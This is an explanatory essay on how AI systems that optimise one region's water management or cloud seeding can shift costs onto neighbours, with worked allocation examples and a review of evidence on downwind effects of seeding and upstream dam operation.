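# AI Systems That Optimise a Region's Water or Weather at Its Neighbours' Expense

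## What it means for one region to gain what another loses

Rivers, clouds and air cross borders, and so do the effects of managing them. A region can hold back water behind a dam, spray particles into passing clouds to bring down more rain or snow (cloud seeding), or, in theory, cool its own climate. Any of these can benefit that region at its neighbour's expense. People have long made such decisions, and they increasingly use software that forecasts the weather, compares the options and recommends one. The recommendation depends on which results the designers chose to count. If they counted results in only one region, the software will recommend whatever is best for that region, regardless of how it affects people across the border.

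Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) describes how dispatchers in Ningbo, a port city in eastern China, use an AI forecasting model to run their flood-control reservoirs. Releasing too much water before a storm could leave the city short afterwards, while releasing too little could leave the reservoirs without enough room for the flood. The model runs a full flood scenario for the Yongjiang River basin in five to ten seconds, compared with five to ten minutes using the older method. Every five minutes it updates its advice on how much to release, how much to store later and how much room will remain when the flood peaks. The dispatchers can see all 16 main reservoirs together, and they still adjust the releases themselves. The city bears both the water-supply and flood risks, and its decisions do little harm to anyone else because the Yongjiang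 reaches the sea inside the municipality. If the same software were used just upstream of a border, its calculations would leave out the farmers on the other side.

The cloud-seeding operator could be the National Centre of Meteorology in the United Arab Emirates. Vasundharadevi (2026) reports in *Drones, AI and nano-salt* that the centre watches for suitable clouds with six radar stations and sends up one of four aircraft when it finds one. Its research programme has produced an AI tool that identifies seedable clouds from satellite and radar data and forecasts rain up to six hours ahead. The centre had flown 110 seeding missions in 2026 by the start of August, according to Ata (2026) in *The UAE has already carried out 110 cloud-seeding missions this year*. Vasundharadevi writes that conventional seeding materials can raise precipitation by up to 15 per cent. Residents are promised more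 dependable rain from clouds already passing overhead, but scientists dispute whether seeding those clouds leaves noticeably less rain for the places they reach next.

Some reservoir operators also seed clouds. Idaho Power, an American utility that relies mostly on hydroelectric plants, does so from November to April to help fill its own reservoirs, and gets roughly 10 per cent more precipitation on average, according to National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?* (2026).

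### What the software counts

A system's *objective* is the quantity its makers built or trained it to maximise or minimise. A *regional optimiser* is an AI system that chooses interventions to score as well as possible on an objective covering one region. A *spillover* is an effect of one region's intervention on another region that had no part in the decision.

An objective for a dam usually has several parts. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulated control problems for testing learning software, includes a reservoir where the software decides how much water to release each day. It has to meet demand while avoiding floods and starvation, and whoever sets up the simulation gives each part of the objective a weight. A neighbour's loss would count in such an objective only if someone added a term for it with a weight above zero.

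*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models four dams in the Nile basin: Ethiopia's Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and Egypt's High Aswan Dam. In the model, software sets each dam's monthly release for 20 years. It receives separate scores for Ethiopia's hydropower, Sudan's irrigation shortfall, Egypt's irrigation shortfall, and whether the water at Aswan stays high enough to generate power. With only the first score, the same software would become a regional optimiser for Ethiopia. An engineer could cause this by leaving out the other three, even if nobody in Ethiopia wished Egypt harm.

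Both of these simulations are built for *reinforcement learning*, which means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that bring high reward over time. The reward is a number the system receives after it acts. Future rewards matter for a reservoir because a release that earns a high reward today can leave the dam empty in August. The usual method adds up all future rewards but gives less weight to later ones. At a discount factor of 0.99 per month, a reward a year away counts for about 89 per cent of the same reward now.

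When two operators' systems act on the same river, each system's results can depend on what the other does. Researchers model this as a *Markov game*. The game has a state, which for a river might be the month and the amount of water behind each dam. Each player has a set of possible actions. Once everyone has acted, a rule gives the odds of each next state, and each player receives its own reward. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a Markov game to study how learning systems share a resource. In the Nile model of Osika and colleagues, one decision-maker controls all four dams and considers all four scores, so the model is not a Markov game. It would become one if a separate system controlled each country's dams and received only that country's score.

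### A river shared by two regions

Suppose that 100 units of water reach region A in a season. A takes x units, and region B, downstream, gets the remaining y = 100 − x. The benefit, in say millions of dollars, is 10x − 0.05x² to A and 12y − 0.05y² to B. The subtracted terms make each further unit worth a little less than the one before, as when farmers water their best fields first.

An optimiser serving only A keeps taking water as long as another unit benefits A. Once A has taken x units, the next is worth 10 − 0.1x, which falls to zero at x = 100. So A takes the whole river, gains 500 and leaves B with nothing.

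The *joint optimum* is the choice that maximises the total benefit to all affected regions. It occurs where one more unit of water is worth the same in either region, because otherwise moving water to the region where it is worth more would raise the total. Setting 10 − 0.1x equal to 12 − 0.1y, with y = 100 − x, gives x = 40.

| A takes | B gets | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total | Who would choose it |
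|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | An optimiser serving A alone |
| 80 | 20 | 480 | 220 | 700 | |
| 50 | 50 | 375 | 475 | 850 | An even split of the water |
| 40 | 60 | 320 | 540 | 860 | An optimiser serving both regions |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 700 | 700 | An optimiser serving B alone, if B held the tap |

Every unit of water that A gains is a unit that B loses, but the total value of the water ranges from 500 to 860 depending on how it is divided. Most of the lost value comes from the last 20 units that A takes, which add 20 to A's benefit and reduce B's by 220. If A cut back from 100 units to 40, it would lose 180 and B would gain 540, so both would be better off if B paid A any amount between those two figures.

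As the bottom row shows, an optimiser for B would be just as one-sided if it controlled the flow, and it would also leave the total well below 860. The problem comes from combining a narrow objective with control of the flow, and A has that control only because of its location.

In this river the *spillover coefficient*, the amount of water a neighbour loses for each unit the acting region gains, is exactly 1. Measured in benefit instead, B loses three times what A gains when A moves from 40 units to 100. Real coefficients vary. Suppose half of what A takes drains back into the river below its fields, so that the coefficient is 0.5 and B gets 100 − 0.5x. An optimiser serving A still takes 100 units, but B now receives 50 and the total benefit is 975. The joint optimum rises to x = 72, with a total benefit of 1,024. Ignoring B now reduces the total benefit by 49, compared with 360 when the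 coefficient was 1. A's software cannot distinguish the two cases and would recommend taking everything in both.

The coefficient can also be negative, when the neighbour gains too. Sudan at first joined Egypt in opposing the Ethiopian dam, but Osika and colleagues note that Sudan now acknowledges it might benefit from flood regulation, though it still worries about its water supply. The same dam can apparently both help and harm a neighbouring country.

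Adding the two benefits assumes that a unit of benefit in A counts the same as a unit in B, which not everyone accepts. In *Fair allocation of riparian water rights*, Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2024) avoid assuming that the value of water to each country can be measured on a common scale. They first divide the rights to the water, based only on where it enters the river and which countries are downstream, and leave any gains to later trade. They formalise rival principles from real water disputes. Under absolute territorial sovereignty, each country may use whatever enters the river on its own land, which gives A all 100 units in the example. Under unlimited territorial integrity, the countries downstream may claim that water, which gives B all 100. A compromise treats the river as belonging to everyone along it and has each country share its inflow equally with all those downstream, so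 A and B get 50 each. None of these rules produces the figure of 40, or is meant to. They determine which region must pay for water in the later trade. B must buy its water if A starts with the whole river, and A must buy if B does.

### Lines, rings and thermostats

A river is a *common-pool resource*, meaning that it is hard to keep others from using it and each unit taken leaves less for the rest. Fisheries, pastures and aquifers (bodies of groundwater) also fit this definition, but they differ from a river in who can harm whom.

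Two regions pumping from one aquifer draw on the same stock. In their account of shared resources, Perolat and colleagues assume that each unit taken harms all users equally by shrinking the stock. This gives every user a crude way to retaliate. If region A pumps too much, region B can do the same, and A will suffer for it. Carrying out the threat is wasteful, but it gives A a reason to hold back.

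A river flows in one direction. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero model its users as a line from source to mouth, where the users down to any given point can never together use more water than has entered the river by that point. B, which is downstream, can therefore use all the water that reaches it without reducing A's supply. It may be able to respond to A through trade, money, courts or force, but it cannot retaliate by reducing A's water. Wind is similar but less strictly one-way, since it usually blows from one region to the other but sometimes changes direction.

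A system that learns by trial and error gets some feedback when it overuses a shared aquifer, because the water table eventually falls for region A too and lowers the system's reward. If A is upstream on a river, its overuse harms B without affecting A's reward. A's system could train for a million simulated seasons, with B's system learning alongside it, without receiving any signal that B exists.

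Whoever changes the temperature changes it for everyone in reach, rather than taking a share of it as with water. The Emirati programme's latest round of research funding covers what it calls limited-area climate interventions, which Vasundharadevi lists as including work on aerosols and regional solar radiation. If a region cooled itself that way and the cooling spread, its neighbour would become cooler too. The two would then be in dispute over what the temperature should be, not over how to divide a supply. A neighbour that also wanted to be cooler would benefit without having to act, but one that wanted to stay warm would lose and might try to push the temperature back up. A downstream region that loses water cannot respond in kind.

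The atmosphere can also be a common-pool resource. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) lists it with ocean fisheries and forests, because each country's greenhouse gases use up part of what the atmosphere can absorb before the climate changes.

### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's reply

The best-known argument about shared resources comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 described a pasture open to all. Each herder gains the full value of an extra animal, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone. Suppose there are ten herders, and one more cow brings its owner 1 and does 3 of damage in all. The owner bears only 0.3 of the damage, so he adds the cow. Every herder reasons the same way, and the pasture fails. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons and thought that only private ownership or enforced rules could prevent it. A herder who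 foresees the outcome cannot prevent it alone. In the economists' version, as Perolat and colleagues describe it, one user's restraint brings that user no benefit and does not stop the others. This is a *social dilemma*, in which each party does best by taking more, yet all do worse if everyone does.

The two-region river is not quite a tragedy in Hardin's sense. Hardin's herder bore a tenth of the damage, while Region A bears none, so A has even less reason to stop. Hardin's herders also all end up poorer, so they would all sign an agreement to keep fewer cows. A ends up with 500, the most it can get, and has nothing to gain from an agreement unless B or somebody else offers it something. The usual advice for social dilemmas is to show the parties that they are all hurting themselves, which does not work here because A is not hurting itself.

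Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, replied to Hardin with evidence from the field. She disputed the idea that users are helpless to change the rules they live under. She and her colleagues collected many cases of fishers, herders and irrigators who had kept a shared resource going for a long time, often with no government managing it for them. The successful groups had worked out who could use the resource and how much each could take. They watched one another, and they punished rule-breakers lightly at first and harder if they did it again. Where people were strangers and could not talk to each other, however, they overused the resource much as the theory predicted. In laboratory experiments, just letting them talk made them take less.

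Two regional optimisers on one river look more like Ostrom's strangers than her villagers, because they can't communicate unless people build a way for them to do so, and they have no rules to follow unless people write them into the objective or limit what the systems may do. Upstream and downstream regions may still be able to share water, even though the river flows only one way. Farmers at the top of an irrigation canal can leave those at the bottom without water, but they often need the downstream farmers' labour to maintain the canal, and that can be enough to make them share.

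Upstream countries do not always have the advantage, either. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero compared what countries along the Nile withdraw with what each of their rules would assign. They found that the present division, which grew out of the Nile River Agreements, is closer to the rule that favours downstream countries than to the one that lets each country keep its own inflow. Their calculation covers Tanzania, Uganda, South Sudan, Sudan and Egypt, but leaves out Ethiopia, whose dam is the subject of the current dispute.

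## Cloud seeding and the charge of stolen rain

If region A takes a unit of water out of a river, region B plainly loses it, but the effect of cloud seeding on a neighbour's rain is harder to measure. People downwind have worried since the 1940s that seeding leaves less rain for them. Most studies that looked for this loss found a little more rain downwind instead. But the studies are weak, and people who seed clouds for a living wrote some of the most confident ones, so it is still unclear whether the spillover coefficient of cloud seeding is positive or negative.

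### From silver iodide to snow

Cloud droplets can stay liquid well below 0°C, and are then called *supercooled*. Geerts and Rauber (2022) explain in *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation* that a droplet warmer than −40°C freezes only if it touches ice or a particle with an ice-like crystal structure. Such particles are scarce, so a winter cloud over a mountain may hold many supercooled droplets and few ice crystals. The droplets are too small to fall, and they can evaporate when the air sinks on the far side of the mountain.

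Silver iodide has a crystal structure very similar to that of ice, so it can supply the missing particles. Operators burn it in generators on the ground or release it from aircraft and drones. Rising air then has to carry it into a cloud colder than about −3°C, and preferably between −8°C and −20°C. Some of the particles start ice crystals there, when vapour freezes directly onto them or a droplet freezes on contact.

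The new crystals grow with water from the surrounding droplets. Water molecules escape less easily from ice than from liquid water, so air that is just saturated for a droplet is supersaturated for a crystal. Vapour settles on the crystal, which dries the air around it slightly, so nearby droplets evaporate and replace the vapour. The crystal may also collect droplets that freeze when they hit it. Once the crystal is heavy enough, it falls as snow, or as rain if it melts on the way down.

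In the Swiss experiments behind *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth*, a drone burned a seeding flare in supercooled winter cloud, and instruments on a tethered balloon measured the ice crystals four to ten minutes downwind. A useful amount of snow takes longer to reach the ground. Xue, Tessendorf and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation of a Silver Iodide Cloud-Seeding Parameterization in WRF. Part II*, simulated four real operations in Idaho with a weather model. Seeding from an aircraft noticeably changed the cloud and the snowfall in less than an hour, while seeding from the ground took two to three hours. In two of the cases, the wind near the ground blew at about 15 metres per second, fast enough to travel about 108 km in two hours. An operator who starts too close to the target or misjudges the wind may therefore seed someone else's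 land.

A 2017 field campaign in Idaho called SNOWIE provided the clearest observations of the whole process from seeding to snowfall. In three cases with almost no natural snowfall, radar showed lines of new snow downwind of the seeding aircraft. Geerts and Rauber report that 20 minutes of seeding yielded about 100 acre-feet of water in one case, and 24 minutes yielded 275 acre-feet in another. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) During most other SNOWIE flights, natural snow was also falling, and the researchers were still trying to distinguish it from snow produced by seeding.

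Seeding can make snow, but how much it adds over a season is much less certain. GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the auditing agency of the US Congress, cites World Meteorological Organization estimates of 0 to 20 per cent extra precipitation from winter clouds over mountains. The organisation gives no range for summer clouds, because scientists understand the process less well. Some summer programmes use silver iodide, and others use salt, which attracts water and makes droplets large enough to collide and merge.

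The percentages also depend on the baseline. An extra 0.2 inches is a 200 per cent increase in a storm that would have produced 0.1 inches, but only 20 per cent in one that would have produced an inch. Geerts and Rauber complain that operators commonly quote gains of 5 to 15 per cent without making clear whether they mean one storm, the storms they chose to seed or the whole season. If seeding adds 10 per cent to storms that bring half of the winter's snow, the winter's total rises by 5 per cent.

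### Two accounts of what happens downwind

Cloud seeding is suspected of stealing rain because water that falls on A's mountains is no longer in the air. The air that moves on to B contains less vapour and less cloud, and if B's own hills would have brought some of that water down, B gets less rain or snow. Even sceptics accept that the air has lost this water. *California Cloud Seeding and Idaho Precipitation* (MacCracken and O'Laughlin, 1996) calls the loss obvious and says the question is how long it lasts and how far it reaches.

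Seeders could also reduce rain by using too much silver iodide. If too many crystals form, they share the available water and stay too small to fall, so B can lose rain without A gaining anything. Operators occasionally use too much on purpose to weaken hailstorms.

On the rival account, seeding also increases precipitation beyond the target area. Researchers call any change outside that area an *extra-area effect*, and Long (2001), in *Review of Downwind Extra-Area Effects of Precipitation Enhancement*, describes two ways seeding could cause an increase there. The first is that silver iodide and ice crystals drift out of the target area and seed clouds downwind. In the Sierra Nevada, a research aircraft followed a seeded strip of cloud for 100 km, and about a tenth of the artificial particles could still form ice at the end. Sunlight deactivates silver iodide, however, so it probably stays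 active for only a matter of hours.

The second way involves the heat that water releases as it freezes, which makes the air in the cloud more buoyant. The cloud may grow taller and wider, last longer and rain for longer as it travels. Cold air sinking out of it can spread along the ground and push up warmer air, which forms new clouds. Most of this applies to summer storms. The same motions could also suppress rain elsewhere, because air that rises in one place has to sink in another.

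Both accounts could be true of the same storm. The extra particles might bring B more snow over the first 150 km, while the slightly drier air brings slightly less to region C, farther downwind. A study that measured snow only as far as B would miss the loss in C.

Long recounts how Hobbs and Radke, in the 1970s, proposed moving snow from the wet western side of Washington State's Cascade Mountains to the dry eastern side. They would overseed the clouds on the western, upwind side to produce smaller, slower-falling crystals that would blow over the crest before landing, giving the eastern side more snow at the western side's expense.

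The designers of a seeding trial in the Colorado River basin ruled out seeding when the wind blew from certain directions, because the residents of Silverton, Ouray and Telluride didn't want more snow. The silver iodide sometimes drifted off and came back hours later anyway.

### How much of the passing water seeding takes

*Extra area effects of cloud seeding* (DeFelice, Golden and colleagues, 2013) gives a rough water budget, using Texas as an example. In an average year, enough moisture passes over the state to make a layer of water 7,788 mm deep, and 720 mm of it, or about 9 per cent, falls as precipitation. If seeding increased precipitation by a tenth, the share that falls would rise to about 10 per cent, so seeding would remove roughly 1 per cent of the passing moisture.

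That allows an estimate of the spillover coefficient in a simplified case. The extra rain in Texas would be 72 mm. Suppose the air next crosses an identical region, which also turns about 9 per cent of the moisture it receives into rain. That region would lose about 7 mm, because the other 65 mm would have passed overhead anyway. The coefficient is then about 0.09, compared with 1 for the river in the earlier example. Regions farther along would also lose a few millimetres each. Over a long enough line, the losses would add up to nearly all of the 72 mm if nothing put moisture back into the air.

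DeFelice and colleagues cite an estimate that about 65 per cent of the water vapour over land comes from soil and plants, so part of the extra rain would evaporate and travel on, reducing the neighbour's loss. The loss is also smaller because real programmes treat only suitable clouds and seldom raise a whole state's annual rainfall by a tenth.

Other factors make the neighbour's loss larger. The 9 per cent is an average over the year, including dry days. During a storm, a much larger share of the moisture overhead can fall, and a neighbour under the same storm would lose correspondingly more. The loss also depends on which water the seeding uses. In the budget drawn up by DeFelice and colleagues, the extra rain comes from the cloud's droplets and ice, which shrink from 40 per cent of all the moisture to 39. That is one hundredth of all the moisture but one fortieth of the cloud's water,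 and the loss would matter most to a second ridge just behind the first that depends on the same cloud. Xue and colleagues found that most of the added snow in their Idaho simulations came from vapour instead, which would spread the loss more thinly.

A budget of this kind can rule out large losses of rain downwind, but it can't show that a particular valley 50 km away has lost nothing, because it averages over much greater distances.

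### What rain gauges and radar have shown

The field evidence goes back to the 1950s. These are some of the main projects in which researchers looked for effects outside the target area, as DeFelice and colleagues, Long, and MacCracken and O'Laughlin describe them.

| Project | Design | Result outside the target |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 34 winters | Not randomised; snowfall compared with a prediction from unseeded sites | 14% more out to 120 km, 5% more from 120 to 240 km |
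| Texas, 1999–2001, summer | Not randomised; seeded clouds compared with similar clouds on radar | 25% to 34% of the rain from seeded clouds fell outside the target |
| Santa Barbara, California, 1967–1974, winter | Randomised; 74 seeded rain bands, 78 unseeded | 50% to 100% more, out to about 150 km |
| Florida, second trial, summer | Randomised | 20% more downwind, 10% less upwind |
| Arizona, two trials, summer | Randomised | About 40% less at 65 miles (105 km) |

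In the randomised trials, the researchers chose at random which days or rain bands to seed, so the seeded and unseeded groups should otherwise have been alike. The Utah figures come from a commercial-style operation that seeded whenever conditions looked good. To estimate what would have fallen without seeding, the analysts used records from before the programme began to work out how snowfall at each site related to snowfall at control sites in Nevada, western Utah and northern Arizona, and assumed that this relationship had stayed the same.

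DeFelice and colleagues warn that such relations can shift with the climate or with changes in land use. The Utah result should be treated with even more caution because snowfall was 14 per cent above the prediction both in the target and for 120 km beyond it. Seeding material that travelled far could explain this, but so could a small change in weather patterns that favoured the whole area over the control sites. An earlier version of the analysis found the largest increase, 42 per cent, between 40 and 80 km from the target, but that band had only one gauge, and its record matched the control sites poorly.

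The Santa Barbara trial is better evidence for a downwind gain because it was randomised and its designers planned from the start to look for effects outside the target area. But it covered fewer than 160 rain bands, all in one stretch of coastal California. According to Long, the statistical support in the Florida trial was weak.

The Arizona result suggests the opposite. In 1971 the statistician Jerzy Neyman and his colleague Osborn reported that a site 65 miles from the seeding had received about 40 per cent less rain on seeded days than on unseeded ones (P = 0.025). If seeding made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 40 trials. That is moderately strong evidence on its own, but it is weaker because Neyman's group was looking for distant effects in several experiments and at many places, and a few of those comparisons would come out at one in 40 by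 luck.

Other details make the Arizona loss hard to interpret. MacCracken and O'Laughlin point out that one station had 173 per cent more rain on seeded days, and that rainfall also decreased in the target areas. If the target got less rain, the distant site can't have lost its water to it. Overseeding, which Neyman's group suggested as a cause, might account for both losses.

The Whitetop trial in Missouri shows how seeding can appear to reduce rain when it has had no effect. Rain was much lower on some of the seeded days, and one explanation was that seeding had spread cloud and cooled the ground. *Hypothetical Explanations of the Negative Apparent Effects of Cloud Seeding* tested that idea and found that the seeded days were hotter and less cloudy, and had been for several hours before seeding began. In *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, Neyman concluded that something must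 have gone wrong with the randomisation, and that the trial could not settle whether seeding worked.

DeFelice and colleagues reviewed the Utah, Texas and Santa Barbara work and rejected what they call the "robbing Peter to pay Paul" hypothesis. They describe the effects outside the target area as uniformly positive, usually 5 to 15 per cent, and conclude that seeding typically benefits both areas. Several of them had a stake in this conclusion, as two of the eight worked for North American Weather Consultants, whose staff extended the Utah analysis, one for Woodley Weather Consultants and one for Weather Modification Inc. The review came out of a workshop held jointly by the Weather Modification Association and the American Society of Civil Engineers.

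A commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but "uniformly" is too strong a word for the review's results, which include the 10 per cent decrease upwind in Florida and a 2 per cent decrease in the outermost band in Utah. Of the three main cases, only Santa Barbara was randomised. The reviewers say that earlier assessments were less favourable because they relied on randomised trials that were too short or had too few gauges. They may be right, but much of the favourable evidence then comes from the designs most open to error, and the reviewers call for new randomised trials to check it.

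Wyoming spent about $13 million over nearly ten years on such a trial and found almost no effect on precipitation in surrounding areas, Claims Journal (2014) reported. But the trial couldn't establish an increase inside the target area either. Geerts and Rauber write that its 118 cases would have been enough to detect a gain of 15 to 20 per cent, but the real gain seems to have been so much smaller that more than 1,000 cases would have been needed. Because the trial had so little power to detect a gain in the target area, it provides little evidence about whether there was a smaller loss elsewhere.

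A weather model avoids the problem of chance, because researchers can run the same storm with and without seeding. When Xue and colleagues did this for their four Idaho cases, seeding raised snowfall by 0.08 to 0.41 per cent over the whole simulated area of about 840 km by 400 km. In the target areas the gain ranged from almost nothing to 2.9 per cent, and it approached 5 per cent with five times as much silver iodide. Some places got slightly less snow, but the area as a whole gained snow in every case.

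Most of that gain fell outside the target. In the largest case, seeding added 6,330 acre-feet across the simulated area, but only about 1,040, or a sixth, landed on the eastern Idaho watersheds that Idaho Power was trying to fill. The utility's neighbours got more of the extra snow than it did. Three of the eight researchers worked for Idaho Power, though this result does little to promote the utility's seeding.

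The simulations can't rule out a loss farther away. In the longer runs, some of the air altered by seeding blew out of the simulated area before the run ended, so the simulations couldn't track any shortage of vapour it carried beyond that point.

### The drones over Utah

Seeding is expanding across the western United States because of newer results. In 2023 Utah approved $12 million in one-time funding and $5 million a year after that, the most direct support of any state GAO identified. The Driller's *When the snow won't fall, the drones step in* puts the state's payment to one company, Rainmaker, at $7.5 million for a single winter. Rainmaker flies about 100 drones over western states to release silver iodide inside storm clouds. Officials in Colorado, which is modernising its own ground generators, expect 8 to 12 per cent more precipitation per storm.

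KSL's *Rainmaker touts proof that cloud seeding delivers results* reports that Rainmaker announced it had produced 143 million gallons of water in Utah and Oregon. That's about 440 acre-feet, less than twice the yield of the best 24 minutes in the SNOWIE cases above. The company's drones fly in distinctive patterns, and operators look for matching patterns in radar and satellite images. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* describes the same approach in Alaska, where the company flew seven missions in three hours on August 22 and 23, 2026. It identified seven seeding signatures on radar while natural rain was still falling. Using the method from SNOWIE, Rainmaker calculates that these produced about 57 acre-feet.

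A zigzag on the radar that matches a drone's path is good evidence that the drone made precipitation. But the company that sells the service converted the radar echoes to acre-feet, and radar can't show rain that would otherwise have fallen 100 km farther on.

The most thorough recent fieldwork was Utah's SNOWSCAPE campaign. The state usually evaluates seeding by comparing readings from automatic snow gauges in seeded and unseeded basins, but Utah Division of Water Resources' *SNOWSCAPE 2026* explains that gauges at single points capture only a small part of what happens across a mountain range. To measure more of it, researchers set up mobile radars, weather balloons and other instruments around the Ogden Valley while Rainmaker did the seeding. They collected data from 11 storms between January and March 2026, as Deseret News' *Is cloud seeding the answer to Utah's water problems* (2026)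 reported in September, and are now using them in models that simulate several winters with and without seeding. The state's water agency, which also supports the seeding, is paying for the whole campaign. Utah was already spending millions of dollars a year on seeding when Jim Steenburgh, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, told FOX 13 News, in *New cloud seeding study over northern Wasatch range likely the largest*, that the team wanted to learn whether seeding has a major impact on snowfall and runoff.

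In *Using Synthetic Control to Assess the Climatological Significance of Cloud Seeding* (2026), Kara Lamb and Jared Donohue of Columbia University are trying to get an answer from past operations instead. They have assembled reported seeding activities from 2000 to 2025. A synthetic control is a weighted mixture of untreated places, chosen because together they tracked the treated place before treatment began. The choice of untreated places will matter, since those downwind may have received silver iodide too.

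Snow that falls on Colorado and Utah melts into the Colorado River, so the states downstream want the spillover from cloud seeding there, and under a 2018 agreement they help pay for it. One of the funders was the Central Arizona Project, an agency that delivers river water to Arizona's cities and farms. Hager (2026), in *Arizona water agency steps back from project to boost Colorado River snow*, reported in November that the agency had decided, during a wider fight over the river, to stop funding seeding in Colorado and Utah.

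### Idaho, Henan and Iran

In February 1994 John Peavey, an Idaho state senator, asked a policy group at the University of Idaho to examine whether cloud seeding in California was drying out southern Idaho. MacCracken and O'Laughlin took up the question. Average annual precipitation at five weather stations in southern Idaho rose from 17.4 inches in 1917–1969 to 19.5 inches in 1970–1991. This doesn't rule out an effect from California's seeding, since precipitation might have risen further without it, and MacCracken and O'Laughlin didn't rely on the comparison.

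They relied mainly on distance. The studies they reviewed found effects no farther than 180 miles downwind, and Boise is about 410 miles from the crest of the Sierra Nevada east of Santa Barbara. Over that distance a storm gains and loses water many times. The droughts that worried Peavey had also affected most of the western United States, which a few Californian seeding projects could not have caused. One scientist they consulted remarked that the atmosphere doesn't work like an irrigation canal. They still called the subject open to debate, and strictly speaking it is. The studies don't rule out effects beyond 180 miles, but any loss in Idaho would have been tiny.

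The dispute in Henan, a province in central China, is harder to dismiss. In July 2004 several cities there seeded clouds during a drought. Pingdingshan got more than 100 mm of rain, while Zhoukou, about 130 km to the east, got less than 30 mm. Officials in Zhoukou accused Pingdingshan of intercepting clouds that would have reached them.

An extra-area effect is possible at 130 km, but it would have to be large to explain the gap in rainfall. Suppose seeding added 20 per cent, the top of GAO's range for winter clouds. It would then account for about 17 of Pingdingshan's 100 mm. Even if all of that would otherwise have fallen on Zhoukou, Pingdingshan would still have had 83 mm to Zhoukou's 47. Closing the gap would take an increase of more than 50 per cent, which researchers have claimed for seeded clouds in Texas. At 50 per cent, seeding would account for 33 mm, and giving it all to Zhoukou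 would leave Pingdingshan with 67 mm and Zhoukou with 63.

So the accusation holds only with a very high estimate of what seeding can do and a spillover coefficient of 1. A single summer cloud often forms, rains and disappears within an hour, so it's unlikely that all of its extra water would have stayed up for 130 km and then fallen on one city. Summer rain is also patchy enough to produce such differences without seeding. Zhoukou may have lost a few millimetres of rain, but nobody ran a trial that could show whether it did.

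China has since built the world's largest weather modification programme, and in 2020 its government planned to extend it to at least 5.5 million square kilometres, more than half of the country. A Chinese team funded by an arm of the national weather service compared a seeded area with an unseeded one over 25 years and found over 20 per cent more rain in the seeded area, according to Columbia News Service's *Cloud Seeding Bears Fruit in China, but Remains a Globally Controversial Practice* (2026). The older American trials treated areas perhaps 50 or 100 km across, so they can't show what happens downwind of a programme that seeds much of a continent's interior year after year, which is where the small losses in the water budget would add up most.

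In July 2018 Gholam Reza Jalali, the general in charge of Iran's civil defence, accused Israel and another country of preventing clouds over Iran from producing rain, and spoke of stolen clouds and snow. Ahad Vazife, the head of forecasting at Iran's meteorological service, replied that no country can steal snow or clouds. The United Arab Emirates later came under suspicion too, and in April 2026 a rumour spread that an Emirati cloud-seeding centre had been destroyed.

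Most of this is physically impossible. Israel is about 1,000 km from Iran's western border, several times farther than anyone has detected an effect of seeding. Overseeding can stop an individual cloud from raining, but neither the cloud nor the silver iodide would last long enough to reach Iran. Causing a drought across much of a large country would require removing far more than 1 per cent of the passing moisture for months. The Emirates are just across the Gulf, so seeding there could conceivably have a small effect on Iran's southern coast when the wind blows that way. But they are not upwind of most of Iran, whose winter storms come mainly from the west.

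Even if a seeding centre had been destroyed, rain afterwards would not prove that the centre had been stealing rain. MacCracken and O'Laughlin put the natural variation in precipitation at about ten times the effect of seeding, so a wet month can follow a dry one without any change in seeding. The rumour of the centre's destruction also fits poorly with the 110 missions that the Emirati meteorological centre had flown in 2026 by the start of August.

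A false accusation can still do damage. Vazife warned in 2018 that talk of stolen clouds would keep Iran from finding real solutions to its water shortage, and a government that blames a neighbour has less reason to fix its canals or limit its wells. A region that believes the charge may start seeding in self-defence and spend money on clouds that yield little. The accused region can't easily clear itself, because ordinary rainfall records can't distinguish a very small effect from none. If people come to think that bombing a weather centre brings back the rain, meteorologists and their radars become targets, which endangers the forecasts and flood warnings that both countries need.

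## How control of a river upstream reaches those downstream

A river is easier to measure than a cloud because it crosses the border in a channel, where a gauge can record how much water arrives each day. But the gauge can't show how much would have arrived without the dams and canals upstream. Rainfall also varies so much from year to year that both sides can often find support for their case in the same record.

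An upstream operator affects the amount, timing and quality of the water that crosses the border, and decides how much warning people downstream get.

Less water flows downstream when crops release it to the air, when it evaporates from a reservoir, or when a canal carries it into another river basin. Hydropower consumes almost none, because the water runs through the turbines and continues downstream. A huge power dam can therefore reduce a neighbour's annual water supply by less than a modest irrigation scheme does.

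Storing water upstream changes when it arrives downstream. An operator who holds back the summer flood and releases it in winter may deliver the whole year's volume and still ruin a crop that needed water in June. Holding back the flood may also save a town from flooding.

Water quality can decline even when the volume is right. In the earlier example where half of A's water drained back into the river, B received 50 units after A took all 100. Crops take up water but leave most of the salt behind, so B's 50 units would carry nearly all the salt of the original 100 and be about twice as salty. In 1961, drainage from an irrigation district in Arizona made the Colorado too salty for many crops in Mexico, although the United States was delivering the volume it owed.

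B's losses also depend on how much warning it gets. If A announces a week of low flow in advance, farmers can irrigate early and cities can fill their tanks. Without warning, B has to keep spare water in its reservoirs in case A cuts the flow, but that water takes up room B needs in case A suddenly releases a lot. Both precautions matter more if A's releases change often, as they could with software like Ningbo's, which updates its advice every five minutes.

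### Filling a reservoir and running it

Engineers keep track of a reservoir with a *mass balance*, which works like a bank statement:

water stored at the end = water stored at the start + inflow − releases − evaporation

Suppose region A builds a hydropower dam on the river from the earlier example and uses none of the water for farming. The river brings 80 units in the wet season and 20 in the dry season, and one unit evaporates from the reservoir each season. A wants to end each year with 30 units stored, because water falls farther from a fuller reservoir and generates more power.

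| Year | Inflow | B gets in wet season | B gets in dry season | B's total | Stored at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dam | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| A fills the reservoir | 100 | 49 | 19 | 68 | 30 |
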